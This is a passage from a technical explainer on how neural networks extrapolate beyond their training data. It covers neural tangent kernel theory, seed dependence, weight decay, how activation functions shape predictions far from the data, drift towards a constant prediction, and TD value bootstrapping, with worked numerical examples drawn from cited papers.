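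Petersen and Zech trained 80 networks of 250 hidden units on the same three points, each from a different initialisation, and plotted the results. After 5,000 steps, the curves nearly coincided at the three points and spread apart elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also found that the formula accurately described the variation among networks of finite width. A version of the formula covers value learning too, where the targets contain predictions.

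### Which function training selects

The shape of the trained function is hard to see from the kernel formula, which is a matrix calculation. For wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Jin and Montúfar (2020) restated the formula in terms of curvature in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*.

When K is fixed, gradient descent ends at the parameters closest to the initial ones among all those that fit the data. In the two-parameter model, the perfect fits form the line a + b = 1, and each run goes straight to the nearest point on that line. In the wide networks that Jin and Montúfar study, nearly all the change is in the outgoing weights, so the kinks stay close to their initial positions and training mainly changes how sharply the function bends at each one.

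Suppose that fitting the data requires an extra bend of size B near some input, and that m units with input weights of 1 or −1 have their kinks there. The sum of the squared changes to the outgoing weights is smallest when the units share the bend equally. Each weight then changes by B/m, and the sum is m · (B/m)² = B²/m. This sum is smaller where there are more kinks, and it is larger for one large bend than for several small ones of the same total size.

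In the limit of many units, this reasoning leads to the theorem. Let g be a function that passes through the training points, let g″ be its curvature (its second derivative), and let ζ(x) measure how densely the initialisation places kinks near x, with extra weight for steep units. The trained network is close to the function g that minimizes

∫ (1/ζ(x)) · ( g″(x) − f₀″(x) )² dx

The gap between the network and this function shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden units. Strictly, the theorem applies to the training targets minus a suitable straight line, because a straight line has no curvature and so adds nothing to this measure. Jin and Montúfar show that the result also holds approximately for training on the original targets.

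The integral penalises the curvature of the change, g − f₀, rather than the curvature of g. Training therefore adds the least curved correction that fits the data, and the bends of the initial function stay in the result. The integral also depends on the distributions from which the initial weights and offsets are drawn. If the input weights and offsets come from uniform distributions, and the one for the offsets is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. Bending is then penalised equally across the data, and the correction is a natural cubic spline. If both come from normal distributions with variance 1, the penalty for bending at x = 1 is 4 times the penalty at x = 0. If the variance of the offsets is reduced to 0.1, it is 121 times as large. Different initial distributions can therefore lead to different predictions between the same training points, even after averaging over all seeds.

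For networks with one input, the theorem covers only the interval between the lowest and the highest training input, so it describes how the network fills gaps and not what it does beyond the data. Jin and Montúfar's theorem for several inputs covers any bounded region, including parts far from every example. It replaces the second derivative with a more complicated measure of curvature across all directions. For one uniform way of drawing the weights, the correction has an explicit form:

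g(x) − f₀(x) = λ₁‖x − x₁‖³ + … + λₘ‖x − xₘ‖³ + a linear function of x

Here ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance from x to the training input xⱼ, and the coefficients λ follow from the data. The initial function still appears on the left-hand side, so the prediction in these distant parts depends on the seed.

### Starting from a network that outputs zero

If the disagreement comes from the initial function, one remedy is to make that function zero. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) describes the standard method, mirrored initialisation. Two copies of a network start with the same random weights, and the prediction is the difference between their outputs, times a constant. The difference starts at zero for every input, but training can change the two copies differently. A unit such as ReLU(x − 2), which training never changes, appears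 in both copies and always cancels out. In the infinite-width limit, every seed then leads to the same trained function, q(x) · y.

In theory, a mirrored start avoids a limit on how fast a network's error falls as examples are added. Chen and colleagues proved that, with an ordinary random start, the squared error of a very wide network on new inputs from the training distribution cannot fall faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. For d = 27, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many examples, however smooth the true function is. They also conclude that the theory may not fully explain why real networks succeed, because practitioners normally use random starts and their networks still learn well from high-dimensional data.

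Starting from zero makes predictions outside the training distribution repeatable but not necessarily right. The two-parameter model always predicts 3 at x = 2 if it starts from zero. If the truth is x², the correct value is 4, and the three runs have squared errors of 1, 9 and 1, or 3.67 on average. A zero start removes the 2.67 that comes from disagreement among the runs, but not the remaining 1, which is the squared error of their average prediction. Starting from a = −0.5 and b = 0.5 would have led to exactly x², but there would be no reason to choose that start without already knowing the answer.

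In a network of finite width, the answer also varies from one random initialization to the next, because the kernel itself depends on the random weights. In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated this variance from the variance caused by the initial function. This variance is inversely proportional to the width and remains even if the initial function is zero. Unlike the variance from the initial function, it depends on the training targets. In a test with groups of 100 networks, trained on small sets of images and simplified to be linear in their parameters, the kernel-related variance shrank at the predicted rate.

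### What the theory leaves out

The formula requires a wide network, a small step size, long training and a squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory to classification and other losses, under conditions that keep the training of wide networks close to that of a linear model.

Researchers disagree about how well the formula describes networks of practical size. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement across several architectures, but Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found a large gap. They generated 1,000 data points with 15 inputs each, trained networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on two-thirds of the points, and tested on the rest. The root-mean-square error, averaged over 50 trials, was 0.207 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.063 for the matching kernel formula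 without an initial function. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by about 7% and barely changed the kernel's.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison. The theory predicts that a randomly initialized network keeps part of its initial function, but a kernel fit that starts from zero leaves that part out. The networks also trained for a finite time. The experiment shows that the simplest version of the formula can be inaccurate even with 10,000 units, but it does not show which assumption failed.

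More basically, a fixed kernel rules out feature learning. In a network of ordinary size, training can change what the hidden units respond to, for instance by moving their kinks towards places where the data bend. K then changes during training and comes to depend on the targets. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which image classifiers became less accurate as their training came closer to the fixed-kernel case, which suggests that feature learning is part of why real networks succeed. Once features change, the formula no longer gives the prediction at an unseen input. The seed can still matter, as it does in large models, but one has to measure its effect by training several times.

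### Weight decay and the smallest weights

The formula also leaves out weight decay, a common addition to training that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The penalty is a small number λ times the sum of the squared parameters. It acts on every parameter in the sum, even those of a hidden unit that is inactive on all the data, so it gradually erases what remains of the initial values.

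In the two-parameter model with λ = 0.01, all three starts eventually lead to a = b = 0.4975, which gives 2.985 at x = 2. Petersen and Zech prove that the starting point stops mattering in this way in any model that is linear in its parameters, but its influence can fade slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the error at the training point practically settles within 20 steps, while the difference a − b shrinks by only 0.2% per step. After 1,000 steps, the run that started from (1, −1) still predicts about 2.71 at x = 2. When Petersen and Zech added the same penalty to their 80 networks, the spread of predictions between the training points also narrowed, although their theorem does not cover these networks.

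If λ is very small and training finds the best solution, the result should be close to a network that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all such networks with one input and one hidden layer, where the penalty excludes the offsets and one added straight line. A unit with input weight w and outgoing weight v adds a bend of size |vw|. For a given bend, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it is then proportional to the size of the bend. Training without a penalty in the fixed-kernel case minimizes squared curvature, which favors many small bends. Networks with the smallest weights instead minimize the total amount of bending, so one sharp kink adds the same penalty as several gentle ones with the same total.

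The natural cubic spline and the smallest-weight solution fit the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) differently. The spline gives 0.69 at x = 0.5 and has a slope of −1.5 at the last point. The smallest-weight solution joins the points with straight lines, so it gives 0.5 at x = 0.5 and has a slope of −1 at the last point. Hanin proved that every smallest-weight network extends the line through the two outermost points on each side indefinitely, so these networks all agree outside the range of the training inputs.

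Between the training points, however, they can disagree. Take the points (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). One network can follow |x|, with a single kink at zero where the slope jumps by 2. Another can run flat from −1 to 1, with a jump of 1 at each end. The jumps total 2 in both networks, so both have the smallest weights. Both predict 10 at x = 10, but at x = 0 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, discuss a similar case and report that including the offsets in the penalty breaks the tie. The penalty for a kink at position x is then multiplied by √(1 + x²), so it grows with distance from zero. The single kink at zero has a penalty of 2, and the kinks at −1 and 1 have a combined penalty of 2.83, so the first network is preferred. The prediction at x = 0 therefore depends on whether the penalty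 includes the offsets, a detail that few users of a training program would think about.

Training may never reach these solutions. Park and colleagues proved that the networks with the lowest loss under weight decay approach a smallest-weight solution, even where there are no data, provided that λ shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/width, and more slowly still if the data set also grows. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a network with the lowest penalised loss. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent does so when the penalty gradually vanishes, but leaves the question open.

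Even if training did reach such a solution, the network's predictions could be far off outside the data, because a straight continuation doesn't follow a curved target such as x².

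## What the architecture does far from the data

Every ReLU network, not only one with the smallest weights, eventually continues in a straight line along any fixed direction from the origin. Whatever its depth and width, the network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a ray from the origin crosses a last boundary and stays on one piece from then on. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) state this result as a theorem in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. The theorem follows from the architecture alone and doesn't specify how far out the last boundary lies, so a network could in principle keep bending well past the data.

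### How soon the line becomes straight

Xu and colleagues proved that trained networks straighten quickly. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the infinite-width limit, where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. Take a direction v and a point tv at distance t from the origin. Moving a further distance h in the same direction changes the prediction by f(tv + hv) − f(tv). As t grows, this change per unit of distance approaches a constant slope β, and the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t:

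| ( f(tv + hv) − f(tv) ) / h − β | ≤ C/t

Both β and C depend on the training data and on the direction.

The rate follows from how few kinks lie far from the origin. Along the ray, a hidden unit with weights w and offset b has its kink at t = −b/(w·v), which is usually large only if w is almost perpendicular to v. With a single input and with w and b drawn from the same bell curve, about 3% of the kinks lie beyond 10 on a given side and about 0.3% lie beyond 100, so few remain to change the slope.

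Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in networks of ordinary size. For more than 2,000 combinations of data set, architecture and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded the prediction at about 100 points between the edge of the training data and roughly ten times the data's range beyond it, and fitted a straight line. They measured the quality of the fit by R², which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a line. The paper's main text reports that R² was "always" above 0.99, but its appendix gives the more careful figure of over 96% of cases. R² is a lenient measure over such a long stretch, since even the curve x², sampled from 1 to 11, has an R² above 0.95. The 0.99 threshold is still high enough to distinguish the networks' predictions from a parabola. The networks had two or four layers and various widths, so the pattern extends well beyond the setting of the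 proof.

### Targets that a straight line misses

A ReLU network can match a target function far from the data only if the function is nearly straight along every ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues trained networks with up to eight inputs on 20,000 examples from a small region around the origin and tested them up to 20 times further out. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has kinks but is straight along every ray.

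If the training data for x² end at x = 3, where the slope is 6, the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. The error is then x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 729 at x = 30.

A ReLU network can also extrapolate wrongly when the target is made of straight pieces. According to *Exactness at Inference*, accurate extrapolation requires that the network can represent the target exactly and that the training data are enough to distinguish the target from the other functions the network can represent. The function |x| meets both conditions if the data include its kink at zero, and a ReLU network then continues it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets only the first condition if the data cover just three of them. The network extends the last edge in the data and misses the other 47 teeth.

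Linear targets are the simplest case in which extrapolation can succeed, but even then success depends on the training data. Suppose the model is f(x) = p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x) and the true function is 2x. Training on the single example x = 1, y = 2 moves p to 2 but leaves q at its initial value, because the second unit outputs zero at x = 1. At x = −5 the model predicts 5q, which is 0 if q started at zero, while the true value is −10. Adding a second example at x = −1 moves q to −2, which makes the model correct everywhere.

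Xu and colleagues generalised this to d-dimensional inputs, again for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If the 2d training examples include d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, the network recovers a linear target exactly. They also proved that if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, the network's prediction converges to the linear target at every input as the number of examples grows. Ordinary linear regression needs only d linearly independent examples, but a ReLU network needs more because its function could bend at the origin.

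Experiments with 1, 2 and 32 inputs agreed with the theorem. The error outside the training range was small when the examples surrounded the origin, and much larger when the researchers fixed one input at 0.1 or kept some inputs positive. Real data often have such gaps. For example, if every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the data don't cover the direction that combines a camel with a meadow.

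### The slope of the line

The theorems determine the form of the continuation but not its slope, which can change with small details of the data. Suppose the target is cos(2πx) and the network continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at the edge of the data. If the data end at x = 1, the slope there is zero and the network predicts 1 at x = 5.5, where the true value is −1. If they end at 0.9, the slope is about 3.7 and the prediction at 5.5 is about 18.

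When a network has several inputs, its output has its own slope in each direction. Each slope also depends on the random seed, because training never updates some of the hidden units.

Straight-line scores make a classifier most confident far from the training data, where it has the least evidence. A classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the scores of two classes are 0.1t and 0 at distance t, the probability of the first class is 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens along almost every direction. Multiplying an input by a large enough factor pushes the probability of some class arbitrarily close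 to 100%, provided that no two classes have identical slopes there.

### Other activation functions

The ReLU is one choice of activation function, the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its input, and networks with other curves extrapolate differently. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant along every direction, and that the constant depends on the direction. For networks with one input and tanh or the similar sigmoid function, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) showed in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the gap to the constant shrinks exponentially with distance. The rate depends on the trained weights. A unit that computes tanh(x) is within 0.005 of its limit at x = 3, but one that computes tanh(0.01x) has reached only 0.03 there and doesn't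 get as close to its limit until x = 300.

The constant can differ from the last value in the data. In *Exactness at Inference*, a network of 64 sigmoid units learned x² between −3 and 3, where the largest value is 9. Its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, behaves less intuitively. It multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve below z, so a single unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other. One might expect a GELU network to grow on one side only. But a network usually contains units facing both ways, and two opposite units add up to

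xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

which behaves like |x| far from zero. Of the 64 units in a GELU network trained on x², 34 faced right and 30 faced left, giving final slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Fourteen of 15 such networks grew on both sides. In the exception, every unit faced right, and the prediction levelled off on the left.

Design features other than the activation also affect extrapolation. For example, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, keeps an infinitely wide network's average prediction bounded.

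A network can extrapolate correctly when its activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough to include the flat ends, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Networks with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic targets with one hidden layer but failed with three, because repeated squaring introduces higher powers.

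Ziyin and colleagues proposed the Snake activation, x + sin²(x), for repeating targets. Like Fourier features, it builds a repeating pattern into the model. A plain sine would do this too, but it is hard to train because shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many equivalent solutions. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height. The researchers also proved that a wide enough Snake network can match any continuous periodic function along the whole line. As with the universal approximation theorem, though, training may not find the right weights.

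Dakhmouche and Gorji tried a less specific change, adding together sigmoid networks of different depths. This reduced the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh function. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest test window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest. Their theorem implies that this advantage fades, since a sum of functions that each approach a constant also approaches a constant.

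### Building the nonlinear step into the network

If ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well, a designer can try to arrange the model so that they only have to learn linear functions. Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why graph neural networks often handle much larger cases than they were trained on. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. A small ordinary network does the learned part of this calculation.

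The shortest route through a graph is a good example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it by repeating one update at every node u:

distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [ distance(v) + length of the link from v to u ]

Suppose two neighbours of node u lie 3 and 5 from the start, and their links to u have lengths 4 and 1. The candidate distances for u are 7 and 6, so its new distance is 6. If the architecture already takes a minimum over neighbours, the learned part only has to add two numbers. That task is linear, so the learned part can still work for links far longer than any in the training data. If the architecture takes a sum over neighbours instead, the learned part has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear. Both designs can fit the training graphs, but in the experiments the networks with a minimum had much smaller errors on unfamiliar graphs.

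The same reasoning applies to finding the highest degree in a graph, which is the largest number of links at any node. Xu and colleagues proved that a simple wide network that ends by taking a maximum over nodes learns the correct function if the training graphs vary enough in their highest and lowest degrees and in how many nodes have each. A training set of closed rings does not meet this condition, because every node in a ring has two links. In experiments, networks trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs of 50 to 100 had larger errors when the training graphs were rings, ladders or graphs with four links at every node.

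Sometimes the nonlinear step is easier to build into the input than into the architecture. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network an extra input for each pair of bodies, equal to the mass of one times its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This added no information, since the network could already have computed it from the masses and positions. It still reduced the errors at unfamiliar masses and distances, because the remaining calculation was close to linear.

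In all these cases, someone knew enough about the problem to choose the minimum, the maximum or the force law. *Exactness at Inference* makes the same point about networks with built-in symmetries. If a network is built so that rotating the input cannot change its output, it handles every rotation correctly, including rotations absent from its training data, but this design doesn't help with other changes to the input.

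### Conditions for stable extrapolation

A designer who doesn't know the target's formula may still know that the target is very smooth. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) analyzes how far from the training data this assumption helps. Many earlier guarantees bound the error on new inputs by the error on familiar inputs plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. That distance does not shrink as the training set grows, so these guarantees are useful only for small shifts.

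Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is holomorphic, which roughly means that it has a convergent power series around every point, even if the inputs are complex numbers. They also limit its size over a region of complex inputs that extends past the training data. The training inputs fill a cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box. In the simplest case, every coordinate of the box runs from −ω to ω. The target's roughness is described by a list of numbers b, one for each input, and a budget ε. For a chosen p between 0 and 1, extrapolation is stable if the numbers in b shrink fast enough and

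( (ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1 ) · (sum of b) < ε

The error everywhere in the box then falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of training examples, so for p = ½ it falls roughly as 1/m. The first factor is about 2.8 when ω = 1.1 and about 51 when ω = 2, so reaching 100% past the data instead of 10% requires the sum of b to be about 18 times smaller.

Problems with many inputs can be more favourable than problems with few. In many scientific models, the output depends increasingly smoothly on the later inputs, so the test box can stretch further in those directions. Under strong enough conditions, its sides can grow without limit.

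This is consistent with the argument that training data alone do not determine the prediction. The term r·ReLU(x − π), which is zero inside the training window, has a kink, so it is not holomorphic. The term 0.001 · (x/π)⁴⁰ is holomorphic, but the limit on size excludes it because it becomes enormous a short way outside the window. That limit is an assumption about how the target behaves where there are no data.

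The theorem also concerns specially constructed families of tanh networks and assumes that training finds the best member, which standard training does not guarantee. Adcock and colleagues still saw the predicted behaviour in ordinary networks that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the motion of a fluid. The error on shifted inputs fell steadily as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs.

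### Drift towards a constant

Most of the results so far concern a few numerical inputs that grow large. Photographs and sentences can be unfamiliar without being large, and networks tend to respond to them in another way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that predictions for such high-dimensional inputs drift towards the best single answer for the whole training set, which they call the optimal constant solution. Its value depends on the loss:

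| Loss | What the network predicts | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | A number | The average training output |
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The share of each class in the training data |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of all training outputs |

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight data sets with image networks and a language network. The shifts included added noise, sketches in place of photographs, clip art in place of product pictures, skin images from other countries, and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The OOD ("out of distribution") score is the average probability the classifier assigned to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two sets, and 1 means it separated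 them perfectly. Across the data sets and all three losses, predictions tended to be closer to the constant when the score was higher.

The score is a rough measure. If a test set contains only one common type of training image, the classifier can easily recognise the set and the score is high, even though the network has seen many such images. The reviews are also weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified. A network is often less sure of such cases, and that alone would put its predictions nearer the constant.

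In the networks that predicted a mean and a spread, the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis requires. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero. Results from classifiers with equally common classes fit both explanations, because scores near zero also give every class the same probability.

### Why the signal fades

A layer multiplies its input signal φ by a table of weights W, adds offsets b (also called biases), and applies the activation. Kang and colleagues found that W·φ in the later layers shrank as the inputs became less familiar. Training had tuned the weights to the few directions in which signals from training inputs lie, and signals from unfamiliar inputs lay more outside them. With little signal left, the offsets determined most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero and computed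 the rest of the network, the output was close to the optimal constant.

A small model shows why offsets can end up near the average. Suppose that each of n training examples switches on a feature of its own, with weight aᵢ, and that all examples share one offset b, so the prediction for example i is aᵢ + b. With squared loss, each gradient step changes aᵢ in proportion to the error on example i, and changes b in proportion to the sum of all the errors. If every parameter starts at zero, b therefore always equals a₁ + … + aₙ. Once the model fits the data, aᵢ = yᵢ − b, and adding these up gives

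b = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / (n + 1)

With 1,000 examples and an average output of 6, b is 5.994. An unfamiliar input that switches on none of the features receives this value.

The calculation is only an analogy, because real networks share features between examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the kernel formula to networks whose kernel changes during training. The expected prediction is again the initial output plus a correction from every training example. The final offset shifts all predictions equally, so part of each correction applies to every input.

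Kang and colleagues also analysed deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. When these networks are sufficiently deep and wide, training tends to produce layers that respond to almost a single direction. If a signal has no component along that direction in even one layer, it nearly vanishes. The researchers showed that the final offset depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This offset matches the optimal constant only if those labels have the same proportions as the whole training set, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

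The drift has exceptions. Adversarial inputs, deliberately altered to mislead the network, produced larger internal signals in a digit classifier than ordinary digits did and moved its outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs drifted to the constant when the pictures were blurred. But when the researchers added random black and white specks, its signals grew and it predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a lot of something the network responds to. Kang and colleagues do not claim to be able to predict which shifts will do this.

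### Scaling an input and replacing it

A prediction cannot both grow without limit and settle on a constant, but the two patterns come from different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues moved outwards along a fixed direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly replaced familiar images with unfamiliar ones of similar size. One simple model can do both. Suppose that an input x has 512 numbers and the model predicts

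f(x) = 4 + 10 · (u·x)

where u is a direction of length 1 that training has picked out. Half the training inputs equal u and half equal −u, so the training outputs are 14 and −6, and their average is 4. A random input of length 1 has a component along u of typically about 1/√512, or 0.044 in size.

| Input | Component along u | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 14 |
| Familiar, multiplied by 100 | 100 | 1,004 |
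| Unfamiliar, same length | 0.044 | 4.4 |
| Unfamiliar, multiplied by 100 | 4.4 | 48 |

Changing an input's direction moves the prediction to the average, and increasing the input's length moves it away again. When the input is a single number, the only new direction is the reverse. This may be why predictions drift to a constant mainly with high-dimensional data.

The two sets of theorems are compatible for the same reason. Kang and colleagues restrict their analysis to inputs of length at most 1. Without offsets, multiplying the input of their ReLU networks by 100 would multiply the output by 100. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled up.

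*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the findings differently, arguing that softmax and normalisation keep outputs bounded, while plain regression networks with few inputs have no such limits. That is part of the answer, but Kang and colleagues also found the drift with squared loss, where outputs have no upper limit, and saw the signal fading in networks without normalisation. The kind of change to the input therefore seems to matter at least as much.

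In reinforcement learning, inputs can differ from the training data in direction or size. A camera image from a new room differs from the training images more in direction than in size. An agent can also increase a motor command, and if the network extends an upward linear trend beyond the data, the estimated value can keep rising towards the most extreme command.

### When the average return is a cautious estimate

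If a network learns to predict returns with squared loss, the best constant prediction is the average return in the training data. Whether that average is a cautious estimate depends on how the data was generated.

Kang and colleagues built a case in which reverting to average predictions makes an agent cautious. The agent sees a picture and either names one of ten classes or abstains. It receives 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network predicts the reward of each option, and the agent chooses the option with the highest prediction. In the training data, a given class is right for one picture in ten, so naming it gives an average reward of (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, while abstaining gives 0. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions approached these averages and the agent abstained more often, although nobody had trained it on noisy pictures. An ordinary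 classifier never abstained, because its optimal constant is the share of each class in the training data, and abstaining is never the correct label. The reward-predicting agent received more reward than the classifier on unfamiliar pictures in all four data sets tested.

The result would reverse if the record came from a skilled decision-maker. Suppose the data contain only the options this person chose, and that they named a class only when confident and were right 95% of the time. The average recorded reward for naming a class is then 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, which beats the 0 for abstaining. An agent whose predictions drift to the averages would therefore name a class for a picture it cannot recognise. It would switch from abstaining to naming once the recorded accuracy passed 80%, where the average reward for naming is zero. Medical records could have the same flaw. If doctors gave a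 risky drug only to patients likely to benefit, its average outcome would look good, and the agent would apply that optimistic estimate to an unfamiliar patient.

Another problem arises when the network takes the action as part of its input and has one output for all actions. The constant is then the average return over the whole record, and every sufficiently unfamiliar action receives it. Suppose this average is 50. In a situation where the best familiar action is worth 20, an untried action with an estimate near 50 looks better, even if its true value is −100. Where a familiar action is worth 80, the same estimate keeps the agent from trying the untried action. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left Q-learning, whose training targets contain estimates, as an open question.

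Later experiments with a language model showed that the default can come from a small part of the data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained the pretrained model Llama 2 7B on quiz questions. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model's answers drifted towards those given for unfamiliar questions in this training. When the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while familiar questions had all four letters equally often, the model moved towards answering B half the time and C the other half. When unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions did not have this effect.

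Rewards also shifted the default. In one experiment, the model received 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged 2/4 − 3 × 3/4 = −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

The same team trained reward models to score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In every case, half of the familiar training examples were correct. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the scores of unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, and if all were wrong, they drifted towards 0. When a language model learned from such scores, overestimates did more harm than underestimates. The team therefore trained reward models to avoid high scores on unfamiliar inputs. Language models trained with these reward models made fewer factual errors in biographies and plot summaries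 than those trained with standard ones.

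## Value estimates that are trained on other value estimates

In the examples so far, the training target at each input was a fixed number, such as a recorded output or the reward for a single decision. An agent that acts over many steps often has no such number, because the return of an action depends on what happens afterwards. Temporal-difference learning therefore builds the target partly from the network's own estimate for the next state. An estimate at an input with no data can then become part of the target at an input with plenty of data.

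### Learning from the next estimate

The most direct way to learn Q(s, a) is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards and use the total as a regression target. This Monte Carlo method uses only recorded rewards, but it needs complete episodes, and the total reflects the policy that produced the episode, which may not be the one being evaluated.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning needs only single transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The policy under evaluation supplies the next action a′, and the target is

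target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

The TD error is the target minus Q(s, a). If γ is 0.9, the reward is 1, Q(s, a) is 5 and Q(s′, a′) is 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the TD error is 5. With a table of values and a step size of 0.1, the new Q(s, a) is 5.5. Using one estimate in the target for another is usually called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′.

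A network makes the same correction with a gradient step, but the step treats the target as a constant. It uses only the slopes of Q(s, a), even though Q(s′, a′) depends on the same parameters, so the step usually moves the target too.

The record always contains the next state s′, but it may not contain the action a′ in that state. Suppose every patient in a medical record stayed on a drug for a week, and the policy under evaluation stops it on the third day. The target for the second day then includes the value of stopping, which no doctor tried. The network has to extrapolate that value, and it is then trained on the result just as it is on any other part of the target.

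### A chain with an untried action

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a chain of states, and three states are enough to show it. Action a leads from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to the end of the episode. All recorded rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the record contains only action a. The policy being evaluated takes a in states 1 and 2 but a different action, b, in state 3.

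If a table stores the values, no transition updates Q(3, b), so this entry keeps its initial value. If that value is +1, the target for Q(2, a) is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the target for Q(1, a) is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An initial value of −1 reverses the sign of both targets.

| Entry | Bellman equation from the record | Start at +1 | Start at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(3, b) | none | 1 | −1 |
| Q(2, a) | 0 + 0.9 × Q(3, b) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
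| Q(1, a) | 0 + 0.9 × Q(2, a) | 0.81 | −0.81 |

Both tables satisfy every Bellman equation available from the record, so every TD error is zero and further training changes neither table, even with more copies of the same episode. If the policy took action a in state 3 as well, the recorded outcome would be the end of the episode with a reward of zero, and training would bring all the values to zero from any starting point.

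The effect shrinks with distance, because an untried action k steps ahead contributes its initial value times γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. After 100 steps, 0.003% of the initial value remains if γ is 0.9, and 37% remains if γ is 0.99, a common choice.

### The formula for wide value networks

In a network, training on the recorded actions also moves the estimate for the untried one. Zanger and colleagues derived the result for infinitely wide networks. Let X be the list of recorded state–action pairs, and let X′ be the list of pairs that follow them, each made up of the next state and the action that the policy takes there. With r for the list of rewards, f₀ for the initial function and K for the neural tangent kernel, the trained network computes

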